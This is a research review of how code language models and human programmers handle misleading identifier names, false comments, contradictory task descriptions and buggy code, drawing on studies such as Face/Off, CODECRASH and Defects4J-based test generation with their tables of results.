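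Comments from failed solutions made no significant difference, but that comparison is weak. The stronger models had failed on hard problems, which the weaker ones could hardly ever solve anyway. So Pan and colleagues took the problems that one source, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had solved and corrupted its comments. A language model replaced the algorithm or one key step with something wrong and left the rest alone, changing about 2.3 of 10 lines. The pass@1 scores on the same problems were:

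| Model | No added comment | Correct comment | One step corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |

One wrong step in the comment removed all or most of its benefit, but only Qwen3-8B scored significantly lower than it did without a comment. If the models had always followed the corrupted comments, they would have solved almost nothing, because the comments described methods that don't work. Gemma still solved 74% of the problems, so it must usually have departed from the comment. A few corrupted comments may still have described a workable method, since the researchers checked only 50 by hand. The prompt still included the full, correct problem statement, which probably made the recovery possible. This is the best evidence here that a model can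 write correct code despite a single wrong statement.

Comments about an unrelated problem did much more harm, lowering pass@1 by 20.8 points on average. Random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9 points. The small difference suggests that most of the harm came from placing irrelevant text there, and a little from models following the comments.

The order and tone of the comments mattered less. Shuffling the lines of a correct comment preserved about two-thirds of the gain, and phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" made no significant difference for the two models tested. Replacing specific details with vague ones lowered performance by 5 to 7 points. These comments explain how to solve a problem, whereas a docstring mostly specifies what the function should do, so a wrong docstring may be harder to recover from.

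### Following, guessing or failing

A model given a faulty description can follow the wrong statement, work out the intended task anyway, or fail for an unrelated reason. Pass@1 with the original tests counts both the first and third outcomes as failures. Larbi and colleagues sorted 3,114 crashes by type and found 2,573 type errors, which Python raises when, for example, a test passes the wrong number of arguments. These errors could come from following a changed signature or from an ordinary mistake.

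A pass is also ambiguous, because a model that joins the strings in the contradictory `concatenate` problem may have relied on the function's name, the first half of the docstring, or its memory of HumanEval. Pan and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, as did Akli and colleagues for half of their study. LiveCodeBench dates its problems so that researchers can avoid those published before a model's training, but this rules out memorisation only for problems newer than the model.

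*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effect of memorized code from the effect of the prompt. The researchers had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each reference solution from two benchmarks and write a description to match. GPT-5 could also rename the function if the old name would be misleading. The resulting prompts were consistent but closely resembled familiar ones, and the researchers scored the answers with new tests.

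On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, the models lost an average of 12% of their original score. On BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks that use many libraries, they lost 46%. Rewording the original descriptions without changing the task lowered scores by only 0% and 5%, respectively, so the new wording wasn't the main cause of the drop. Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the failed code was to the original solution, to find out whether models were falling back on it. This check is imperfect because a correct answer to the new task differs from the original solution in only one place, so it would also look similar.

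Checking each answer against both behaviours would be clearer, as Jones and Steinhardt did for names and *When Specifications Conflict* did for documentation and tests. If an answer passes the old tests and fails the new ones, the model has reverted to the old task. If it fails both, the model has made some other mistake. This check would work for "return the last duplicate" but not for "return a string as an integer", which doesn't specify a definite program.

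As with `product_plus_2`, the correct answer to a contradictory prompt depends on what the programmer intended. Larbi and colleagues treat the unaltered task as correct, which is reasonable if the contradicting text is a mistake. But if the programmer had deliberately changed the requirement to an integer and forgotten to delete the rest, the wrong program would pass the same tests.

Asking a question avoids this problem, and some benchmarks allow it. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models either write code or ask one question. But models can also ask too many questions. Wu and Fard built a system around ChatGPT that writes a draft, looks for questions to ask and then revises the code. On faulty prompts, it asked questions 73% of the time, versus 14% for ChatGPT alone, and pass@1 rose from 31% to 40%. On the original HumanEval prompts, where the model was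 supposed to answer with code immediately, it asked so many needless questions that pass@1 fell from 66% to 27%.

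## Misleading names in code that a model reads

Finished code is easier to study than a contradictory description, because running it shows what it does. Renaming an identifier everywhere it occurs leaves that behaviour unchanged, so researchers can give a function a misleading name and still know the right answer. Here is one function under three names:

```python
def add(x, y):
    return x + y

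def func0(x, y):
    return x + y

def product_plus_2(x, y):
    return x + y
```

Every version returns 7 for 3 and 4. If a model describes `add` correctly but fails on `func0`, it was relying on the helpful name. If it describes both correctly but says that `product_plus_2` multiplies its inputs, the wrong name misled it. Comparing only `add` with `product_plus_2` would mix up these two effects, so a good experiment also needs an opaque name like `func0` as a control.

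### Face/Off

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with a set of renamings they call Face/Off. They gave each function three new sets of names:

- similar names, which a small language model picked as close replacements
- opaque names, such as `func0` and `var0`
- misleading names, copied from another function chosen at random

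The misleading version of each function used names from another function, matched by type and order. The other function's name replaced the original function's name, its first parameter's name replaced the original first parameter's name, and so on. Only names defined in the code itself were changed, so calls to outside functions still gave the models some accurate clues. Nobody checked that the two functions did different things, so a few of the new names may not have been misleading.

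The main tests used 600 functions with descriptions from a public dataset. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits a function, and guessing gives 50%. In search, it ranks functions by how well they fit a description. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), where a function in first place earns 100, one in second place 50, one in third place 33, and so on. For one-sentence summaries, ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording matches the human description, in the same order. These are the results for some of the models:

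| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Opaque | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching (accuracy) | Llama 3 70B | 93.96% | 91.77% | 87.56% | 70.61% |
| matching (accuracy) | GPT-4o mini | 88.26% | 84.65% | 79.73% | 67.89% |
| search (MRR) | CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| search (MRR) | OpenAI's text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |
| summarisation (ROUGE-L) | GPT-4o mini | 17.81 | 15.33 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
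| summarisation (ROUGE-L) | CodeBERT | 19.50 | 13.24 | 13.75 | 9.84 |

Every model scored lowest with misleading names on all three tasks. On the matching task, Llama 3 lost 6 points when the names in the code became opaque and another 17 when they became misleading, so misleading names lowered its score more than meaningless ones did. GPT-4o mini lost about 9 points and then about another 12. It is unclear how much of GPT-3.5's loss came at each step, because the paper gives its accuracy with opaque names as 67.61% in one place and about 71.5% in two others.

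All of these models were at least two years old when the paper appeared in September 2026, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

A drop in matching accuracy doesn't show that a model treated the misleading names as accurate. Three of the four models made nearly all their new errors by rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-3.5 accepted 57% of the correct descriptions with the original names but only 15% with misleading ones, and still rejected almost every wrong description. It may have answered "no" whenever the words in the code and the description didn't match. Llama 3 was the exception because it also accepted 18% of the wrong descriptions, up from none with the original names.

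The summarisation scores have a different weakness, because ROUGE-L scores depend mostly on whether a summary mentions the right topic, and a reader can often get the topic from the vocabulary alone. When Shen and colleagues put all the tokens of each function in random order but kept the accurate names, GPT-3.5's summaries scored 15.04, which was higher than the 12.76 for intact code with misleading names. The intact code with accurate names scored 18.75.

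### Choosing between two descriptions

To find out whether models believe misleading names, Shen and colleagues showed each model a function and two descriptions. One described what the code does. The other belonged to the function that had supplied the names. The model had to choose, and this is how often it chose correctly:

| Model | Original names | Opaque names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
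| GPT-3.5 | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

This is the best experiment in the paper because a confused model could no longer just answer "no", and every wrong answer under misleading names was the one the names suggested. Opaque names did not make three of the models less accurate, so those models could clearly recognise the functions without help from names. But they chose the wrong description 21 to 27% of the time when the names were misleading.

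GPT-3.5 had a 48% error rate with misleading names, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Its error rate was 19% with opaque names, so not all of its errors with misleading names came from following them.

The other three models still followed the code about three times out of four. Misleading names affected them much less than Jones and Steinhardt found they affected Codex when it wrote functions from scratch. The comparison is loose, because Codex had only a short description to go on besides the name, while these models had a complete function body.

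Misleading names shifted the summaries in the same direction. The summaries still resembled the correct description most, but they were closer to the other function's description than to a random one. So the models tended to blend the two, describing roughly the right operation in the wrong vocabulary.

Shen and colleagues also replaced one name at a time and scored the summaries again. Replacing the function's own name gave the lowest average ROUGE-L (16.78), followed by parameters (18.49) and local variables (19.03). The function's name had more influence even though it occurred only about once per snippet, while the others occurred two or three times. This fits the usual practice of naming functions for their purpose, but position could also matter, since the function's name comes first.

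### Finishing half-written code

The fourth Face/Off task is closer to everyday programming. A model sees a HumanEval signature and the first few lines of the solution, without the description, and writes the rest. The table shows pass@1:

| Model | Original | Similar | Opaque | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.93% | 61.42% | 65.35% | 55.51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20% | 52.28% | 58.26% | 40.94% |
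| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22% | 83.07% | 89.37% | 57.48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.19% | 76.38% | 83.85% | 73.22% |

With misleading names, the models lost between 17% and 34% of their original scores. Opaque names lowered scores only a little, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved slightly. Oddly, all four models did better with opaque names than with similar ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym has its own associations, unlike `var0`, but they didn't test this.

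One example shows how a name can override code that is right in front of the model. The original function computes how far numbers lie from their average, and it begins like this:

```python
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers: list[float]) -> float:
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

GPT-3.5 finished it correctly, and did so again with opaque names. Then it received the same code with names from another HumanEval problem:

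```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line, the only working code GPT-3.5 had, still computes an average. GPT-3.5 overwrote that value with a count of the even numbers, counted the odd numbers as well, and returned the difference between the two counts.

This is a single case, and the paper doesn't count how many of the failures look like it. The figure also seems to include an example call in the input, although according to the text, models received only the signature and the start of the body. As in Jones and Steinhardt's experiment, it's debatable whether following the name is a mistake. A programmer who found this fragment without any description might reasonably suspect that the average was wrong rather than the name.

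### When the code settles the answer

Names were informative in all four of these tasks, since a function's name and its description both indicate what it is for. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control in which a model shouldn't need the name. They took 317 variables from 217 Python projects and asked the model to choose each variable's type, such as list or string, from 15 options. They used only variables whose type is clear from the surrounding code. For example, a variable that starts as `[]` is a list whatever its name is.

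| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| opaque | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| suggesting another type | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the differences from the results with the original names was statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better with misleading names. So these models don't rely only on names, and they use a nearby line when it gives the answer.

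However, the control was much easier than the main tasks. It changed only one variable name, whereas the main tasks replaced all the local names at once. It also required finding a type from one assignment rather than working out what a whole function does. The result shows that a wrong name can be harmless, but it doesn't show whether the models were unaffected because the answer was in the code or because only one name was wrong.

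### Attempts to fix it

Shen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of misleading names by showing models renamed examples with correct answers, and by warning them that the names might be wrong and telling them to replace the names with neutral ones first. These prompts recovered part of the loss on summarisation, but none brought any model back to its score on the original code. GPT-3.5's best score with misleading names rose from 12.76 to nearly 14.08, its score with similar names, compared with 18.75 on the original code.

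They also retrained three smaller models on code with opaque names. CodeT5's summaries scored as follows:

| CodeT5's training code | Original | Opaque | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary names | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| opaque names | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| half and half | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |

Training without meaningful names made the model harder to mislead but worse at reading ordinary code. The other two models showed the same trade-off, gaining 3.6 to 4 points on misleading names and losing 1 to 1.5 on the originals. Mixed training avoided most of the loss but also nearly eliminated the gain on misleading names. Gao and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they subtracted the influence of identifiers, because names are usually right and ignoring them discards useful evidence.

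### Tracing programs with four kinds of bad names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) got quite different results in *When Names Disappear*. They tested larger models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder 480B, on two kinds of Python code: classes written for the ClassEval benchmark, which have descriptive names, and contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, which mostly use names like `a` and `n`. The typical variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench.

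For summarisation, GPT-4o graded the summaries from 0 to 100, and the scores after renaming are averages over several renaming schemes. On whole ClassEval classes, GPT-4o's own score fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and the other three models lost 11 to 20 points. For a class that implements Minesweeper, GPT-4o's summary identified the game under the original names, but after the renaming it described the code line by line and never mentioned a game. On LiveCodeBench the models lost only about 3 points on average, presumably because the original names carried little information.

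The averages don't show whether misleading names were worse than opaque ones. The output-prediction test does, because Le and colleagues report each renaming scheme separately. They kept only the most complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and told the models to work through the code step by step. These are averages over the four models, calculated from their separate pass@1 scores:

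| Names in the code | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | – | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| opaque | `var1`, `method1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| confusable | long strings of near-identical characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| from another field | `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| misleading | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Misleading names lowered scores by only 3 to 4 points. They were the least harmful of the four kinds on LiveCodeBench and about as harmful as opaque names on ClassEval. Confusable names were far more harmful overall. They lowered scores more than misleading names did in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and DeepSeek V3's score on ClassEval fell from 90.0% to 69.3% with them.

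The samples are small. With 37 ClassEval programs, each program is worth 2.7 points, so most of the differences there amount to one or two programs. The number of LiveCodeBench programs is also uncertain, because all the percentages are consistent with 147 answers per condition, not the 480 that 96 programs and five runs would produce. The 14-point loss from confusable names is probably real, since all four models did worse with them, but the ranking of the milder schemes could easily change in a larger test.

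### Names as keys to memorised outputs

Names affect output prediction, which is a little strange because a model can trace every step without knowing what anything is called. Le and colleagues suspected that memory explains the effect. If a model has seen a benchmark program together with its example input and output, familiar names could help it recall the output without working through the code.

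They tested this by giving the programs new inputs with different correct outputs, then counting how often a model gave the output for the old input. They left out cases with few possible answers, such as true or false, where a match could be luck. On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs and Llama 4 Maverick for 9. Confusable names reduced these counts to 5 each, and misleading names reduced them to 2 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama 4 Maverick. On ClassEval, the models hardly ever gave the old output, even with the original names.

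A model that computes the answer from the new input would not normally produce the old output, so this is good evidence that names can trigger recall of memorised answers. It also means that familiar names inflate scores on old benchmarks. In response, Le and colleagues released ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with all four kinds of renaming.

Losing access to memorised outputs can't explain most of the drop in accuracy, though, because misleading names blocked recall more thoroughly than confusable names but lowered accuracy much less. GPT-4o's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 82.9% to 82.3% with misleading names and to 68.7% with confusable ones. A simpler explanation is that a model tracing a program has to keep its variables apart, which is hard when their names are nearly identical. `compute_max` is a bad name for a sum, but it's easy to tell from the other names. The medical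 terms don't quite fit this explanation, because they are also easy to tell apart but still lowered accuracy by 9 points on LiveCodeBench.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict even without the confusable names. Misleading names were clearly worse than opaque ones in Face/Off, but about equal or better in the output-prediction test.

The tasks probably account for much of this. Most Face/Off tasks are about what a function is for, which the code doesn't fully determine and for which names are normally the best evidence. Output prediction has one right answer, which the model can reach without deciding what the function is for. Le and colleagues also made the models reason step by step, which gave them many chances to come across code that contradicted a wrong first impression from a name. The Face/Off prompts for matching and summarisation asked directly for an answer.

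Face/Off takes all its misleading names from a single real function, so they all suggest the same wrong program. For example, `even_odd_count`, `num` and `even_count` all suggest a function that counts even and odd digits. Unrelated names give a model less reason to settle on any particular wrong interpretation. In the odds model, the likelihood ratios of several consistent names would multiply, at least to the extent that the names are independent, and could outweigh the evidence from the code.

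Differences between models complicate both explanations. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven small models on output prediction, and only two did well. The better one, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, scored 63.8% with the original variable names, 64.2% with opaque names and 51.8% with misleading ones. The other, SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. So misleading names can seriously reduce accuracy in output prediction too, while opaque names have almost no effect, as in Face/Off. Abdelsalam and colleagues found even larger losses with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, although they selected cases where names or comments had caused trouble. Larger models may be better at sticking to the code, but nobody has tested this directly by giving small and large models the same misleading names on both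 kinds of task.

Even a strong model may keep a wrong name in code that it describes correctly. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make scrambled JavaScript readable. The model kept wrong names, such as `attraction` for a repelling force, in every standard run, although its own comments described the operation correctly in 15 of 17 runs. It corrected the names when the code was readable from the start.

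### Human readers

Misleading names confuse people too. In research on how programmers read code, a beacon is a recognisable feature that hints at a program's purpose, and names are among the most common beacons. Shen and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Susan Wiedenbeck in which misleading beacons gave programmers false first impressions. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites an ethnographic study in which experienced developers preferred variable names to comments as a guide to what code does.

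Names can mislead even when nobody intended them to. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from popular libraries, with the method names hidden. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others first saw single letters and got the original names later.

The original names helped a lot with three of the methods. Developers who had them from the start understood one method in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who began with single letters needed 12.5 to 22. For two other methods, the original names made the code harder to understand. One of these replaces individual characters in a text, and its parameters are called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Two of the four developers who saw these names from the start wrongly concluded that it replaces one whole string with another,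 while everyone who began with single letters got it right. In the other method, a variable named `targetSting` (a typo in the library) holds a number, not a string. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who began with single letters succeeded.

*How Developers Choose Names* cites this as evidence that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. The design supports a slightly different conclusion, that the names seem to have misled developers who saw them before studying the code and helped those who had already studied it. The developers who started with letters later saw the same bad names, and for the character-replacing method they found the answer only after the first real names appeared. Each group had only four or five developers, so this conclusion is tentative.

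Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, ran a larger experiment. Fifty computer science undergraduates took a supervised computer-based test in which they predicted the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. They had scratch paper but couldn't run the code. The misleading names came from real code, and all the names in one function came from the same subject area. The share of correct answers was:

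| Names in the code | All | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| original variables | 40.5% | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| opaque | 38.7% | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| misleading | 38.0% | 26.2% | 50.0% |

Overall, misleading names were no worse than opaque ones. Both seemed to hurt in JavaScript and help in Python, but each per-language percentage comes from only 47 to 67 answers, and the apparent benefit in Python could be chance. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function's name with `myFunct` in every version except the misleading one. Their "original" code therefore lacked its most informative name, so the experiment can't show how much a good function name helps.

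In most versions, students who answered correctly were faster than those who answered incorrectly, but with misleading names they were slower. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that quick readers believed the names and slow readers traced the code. That's plausible, though careful students may take longer and make fewer mistakes for other reasons.

The small models in Le, Nguyen and Nguyen's study worked on these same functions, so they can be compared directly with the students. With misleading names instead of opaque ones, the two capable models scored 12 and 10 percentage points lower, and the students scored less than one point lower. Students with more than a year of experience gave 15 correct answers out of 27 (55.6%) with misleading names, compared with 17 out of 42 (40.5%) with the original variables. No model showed a similar gain, but chance alone would produce a gap that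 large roughly one time in five, and these "experts" were still undergraduates.

Models trained to reason before answering tended to fail on the same functions as the students. The correlations between their accuracy and the students' ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, while models without this training showed almost no correlation. But the highest correlation came from a model that solved only about 4% of the problems, so failing on the same functions is weak evidence that a model reads code the way people do.

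In a separate set of 50 functions, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen found that the models wrote about as much reasoning before correct answers with misleading names as with opaque ones. Misleading names didn't consistently make the models more confident in wrong answers either. Confidence rose on 24 of the functions and fell on 26. Confident errors were most common when the new names were very far in meaning from the old ones and the model was unusually uncertain about the names as it wrote. The rate there was 10%, but this was just 8 of 80 answers.

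## Misleading comments and docstrings in code that a model reads

Like names, comments and docstrings can be false without changing what finished code returns. Compare two versions of a function that adds its inputs:

```python
def cat(dog, bird):
    return dog + bird

def add(x, y):
    """Return the product of x and y, plus 2."""
    return x + y
```

Both versions return 7 for the inputs 3 and 4. The first uses uninformative names, while the second has a docstring describing a function that would return 14.

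### Animal names and borrowed docstrings

In 2024, researchers tested both kinds of change in one experiment. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 164 reference solutions from HumanEval and asked them to write tests. A test passes only if the model correctly predicts what the function returns for some input, so the share of passing tests roughly measures how well the model understood the code.

| Version of the code | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
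|---|---|---|
| no docstring | 44.7% | 78.5% |
| functions and variables named after animals | 40.6% | 76.6% |
| docstring or comment from another function | 22.1% | 68.1% |

Using random strings as names made no significant difference, and neither did adding the function's own docstring. A wrong docstring, however, halved GPT-3.5's score. For GPT-4, the percentages understate the damage because it also wrote fewer tests, 2,324 with the borrowed docstrings compared with 3,832 with none. The number of passing tests therefore fell from about 3,010 to 1,580. Correct docstrings did help the models write tests that ran more of each function's lines.

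The two changes aren't equivalent, so the experiment doesn't show that documentation influences a model more than names do. Calling a function `cat` suggests no other behaviour, whereas a borrowed docstring describes a complete, different function, usually with examples. An equivalent test would borrow the names from another function too, as Face/Off did. The experiment does show that these models could manage without helpful names or without a docstring, as long as nothing contradicted the code.

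The borrowed examples may also have caused failures unrelated to the model's understanding of the code. HumanEval's examples call the function by name, as in `monotonic([1, 2, 4, 20])`. If a model copied that call into a test for some other function, the test would crash because `monotonic` didn't exist there. In the pass rate, such crashes are indistinguishable from tests that expected the wrong result.

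### False comments, messages and hints

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CODECRASH*, used output prediction, which avoids that problem because the model only has to give the result for one input. They took 800 short functions from CRUXEval, a benchmark of programs written by a language model, and 479 problems from LiveCodeBench, based on human solutions. The CRUXEval functions are all named `f`, while the LiveCodeBench ones have meaningful names.

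They added three kinds of false text. The first was a set of general comments that contradict the code. GPT-4o wrote candidates for each kind of line, such as loops and return statements, and the researchers picked the ones that were clearly wrong. This is one of their examples, with the comments shortened:

```python
def minimumCost(s):
    ans = 0                            # never used again
    for i in range(1, len(s)):         # this loop changes nothing
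        if s[i - 1] != s[i]:
            ans += min(i, len(s) - i)  # redundant step
    return ans                         # always returns zero
```

For the input `'0011'`, neighbouring characters differ only at `i = 2`, so the function adds `min(2, 2)` and returns 2. A model that follows the last comment answers 0.

The second kind put similar messages in Python `print` statements, which run but don't affect the result. The third was a single hint about the specific answer, such as a comment that the return value is 3. GPT-4o wrote these hints by changing the correct answer into a plausible wrong one.

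Lam and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and first had them answer without any reasoning. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. For comparison, it includes two changes that add no false statements.

| Change to the code | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| opaque names | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| useless code added | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| false comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
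| false printed messages | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| false hint about the answer | −7.1 | −17.8 |

False comments did more harm than opaque names, but this comparison has the same flaw as the one with animal names. The useless code, which included branches that never run and functions that nothing calls, is a more informative control because it cluttered the program without describing it wrongly. On CRUXEval it did two-thirds as much damage as the false comments, so distraction alone might explain much of the loss there. On LiveCodeBench it did only a quarter as much. A cleaner control would add the same number of accurate comments, but none of the seven changes in the study did that.

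The general comments are also stranger than anything a programmer would normally write, since nearly every line has a note that it does nothing. When Lam and colleagues put comments on more lines, accuracy fell steadily, and it fell faster for smaller models. A single outdated comment would presumably lower accuracy less than these averages suggest, unless it was as specific as the hints.

Individual models responded to the three kinds of text very differently. These are the scores on LiveCodeBench for four of the stronger ones, first answering directly and then reasoning step by step:

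| Model | Original code | False comments | False messages | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5% | 45.7% | 48.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 73.8% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 89.8% | 86.0% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8% | 39.7% | 44.6% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 90.0% |
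| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | 66.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | 92.3% | 86.0% | 69.3% | 90.8% |

Without reasoning, Claude was largely unaffected by the general comments but lost 32 points to a single hint. Gemini lost 34 points to the comments and 13 to the hint. How much a model relies on a comment therefore depends on what kind of statement the comment makes.

### Does reasoning protect a model?

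Reasoning step by step made all 17 models more accurate on the original code, and usually on the altered code too. Whether it made them harder to mislead depends on how one measures the loss of accuracy. The average loss from false comments fell from 24% to 15% of the original score, but only from 13.5 to 11.0 percentage points. The two measures differ because the original scores were much higher with reasoning.

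Reasoning helped most clearly against hints, reducing the average loss from 11.1 to 4.6 points. A model that traces the program computes the value itself and doesn't need the one in the comment. False printed messages were the exception: the loss was 13.3 points without reasoning and 14.6 with it. Lam and colleagues found that models often included the messages in their reasoning, which makes some sense because a faithful trace has to go through the `print` lines.

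Telling a model to ignore the comments barely raised its score unless it also reasoned step by step. When GPT-4o answered directly, it scored 45.7% on LiveCodeBench programs with false comments without this instruction and 45.9% with it. DeepSeek-V3 gained 2 points when it answered directly and 12 when it reasoned step by step. The larger gain brought it to 82.1%, which was 10 points below its score on the original code.

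Lam and colleagues also tested three models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini has a setting for how much effort to spend, and they used the low and high settings. The table shows the changes in accuracy on LiveCodeBench and the average length of the reasoning:

| Model | Original code | False comments | False messages | False hint | Reasoning tokens, original → hint |
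|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −12.3 | −3.6 | −19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always followed the code, although the hints more than doubled the length of their reasoning. At high effort, o3-mini solved all 479 original problems, but one false comment made it fail about 136 of them. It did worse with more reasoning than with less, even though the extra reasoning helped it resist the general comments. One possible explanation is that a hint looks like a record of somebody running the program. A model that considers this possibility has a reason to doubt its own trace, and longer reasoning gives it more opportunity to abandon the right answer. The accuracy figures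 don't test this explanation.

Lam and colleagues' slides describe one of QwQ-32B's worst failures, in which the model worked out the correct answer, −1, and then came across a comment giving the answer as 12. It tried to prove that 12 was right, couldn't, and kept rechecking its work until it was just repeating "Hmm". It generated more than 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 LiveCodeBench problems. These cases were rare, but they show that a model can trace the code correctly and still treat the comment as something it has to explain.

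A comment can also influence a model even when its score stays the same or rises. In a reversed version of the task, models saw a function and an output and had to find an input that produces that output. The false comments raised direct scores by 4% on average. Many inputs are acceptable, and a comment describing part of the code as useless can lead a model to a simpler input that happens to work. Hints that named a wrong input still lowered direct scores by 20%.

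Reasoning may also protect models better from misleading names than from false comments. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score fell 6.9 points when false comments were added to LiveCodeBench programs, but only 0.6 points with misleading names in Le and colleagues' test. The two tests used different programs, though, and commenting on nearly every line is a bigger change than renaming. All the models in *CODECRASH* date from 2024 or early 2025.

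### When the code has the bug

A programmer who asks for tests usually wants to know whether the code does what it should. If the code has a bug, a model that bases its tests entirely on the code will write tests that treat the bug as correct behavior.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects that has both the buggy and the fixed version of each program. Eleven models wrote tests, two of them both with and without reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues ran each test on both versions:

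| Buggy version | Fixed version | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | accepts the bug ("misguided") |
| fails | passes | detects the bug ("effective") |
| passes | passes | checks behaviour the bug doesn't affect |
| fails | fails | expects something neither version does |

One of the methods compares two pieces of text, which Java can store as a `String` or a `StringBuilder`. The method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even when the types differ, but the buggy version returns false. A misguided test asserts that false is correct.

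When the models saw the buggy code, they wrote an average of 138 misguided tests and 104 effective ones, out of about 3,500. When they saw the fixed code, they wrote 16 misguided tests and 304 effective ones. These are small shares of the total because most bugs appear only for certain inputs, so most valid tests pass on both versions. But of the tests written from buggy code that did distinguish the two versions, more than half passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one.

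Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the buggy code made misguided tests more probable to a model, using a score that averages the logarithm of each token's probability:

$$S(T,C)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|}\log P(t_i\mid C,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here T is the test, C is the code in the prompt, and |T| is the number of tokens in the test. Three open models scored tests written by other developers' models. With DeepSeek-V3, misguided tests averaged −1.21 after the buggy code and −1.31 after the fixed code. If the logarithms are natural, this difference of 0.10 makes each token about 1.1 times as likely on average after the buggy code, and a 50-token test about 150 times as likely. Effective tests showed the opposite pattern, averaging −1.30 after the buggy code and −1.23 after the fixed code.

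### Docstrings that repeat a bug or correct it

Zhao and colleagues examined whether a docstring could counteract buggy code. They had each model read the buggy method and write a docstring describing what it was meant to do. They then asked for tests, using prompts that contained different combinations of the code and this docstring. Every prompt also included the method's signature and other parts of the same class.

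| What the prompt includes | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods with at least one effective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| buggy code and docstring | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| docstring | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| neither | 64 | 95 | 55 |

Adding the docstring to the code made little difference, whereas replacing the code with the docstring nearly doubled the number of effective tests. This suggests that the model followed the code when both were present. However, the same model had written the docstrings from the same buggy code, so some of them probably repeated the bug instead of conflicting with the code. None of the prompts paired buggy code with a docstring that the researchers knew to be right.

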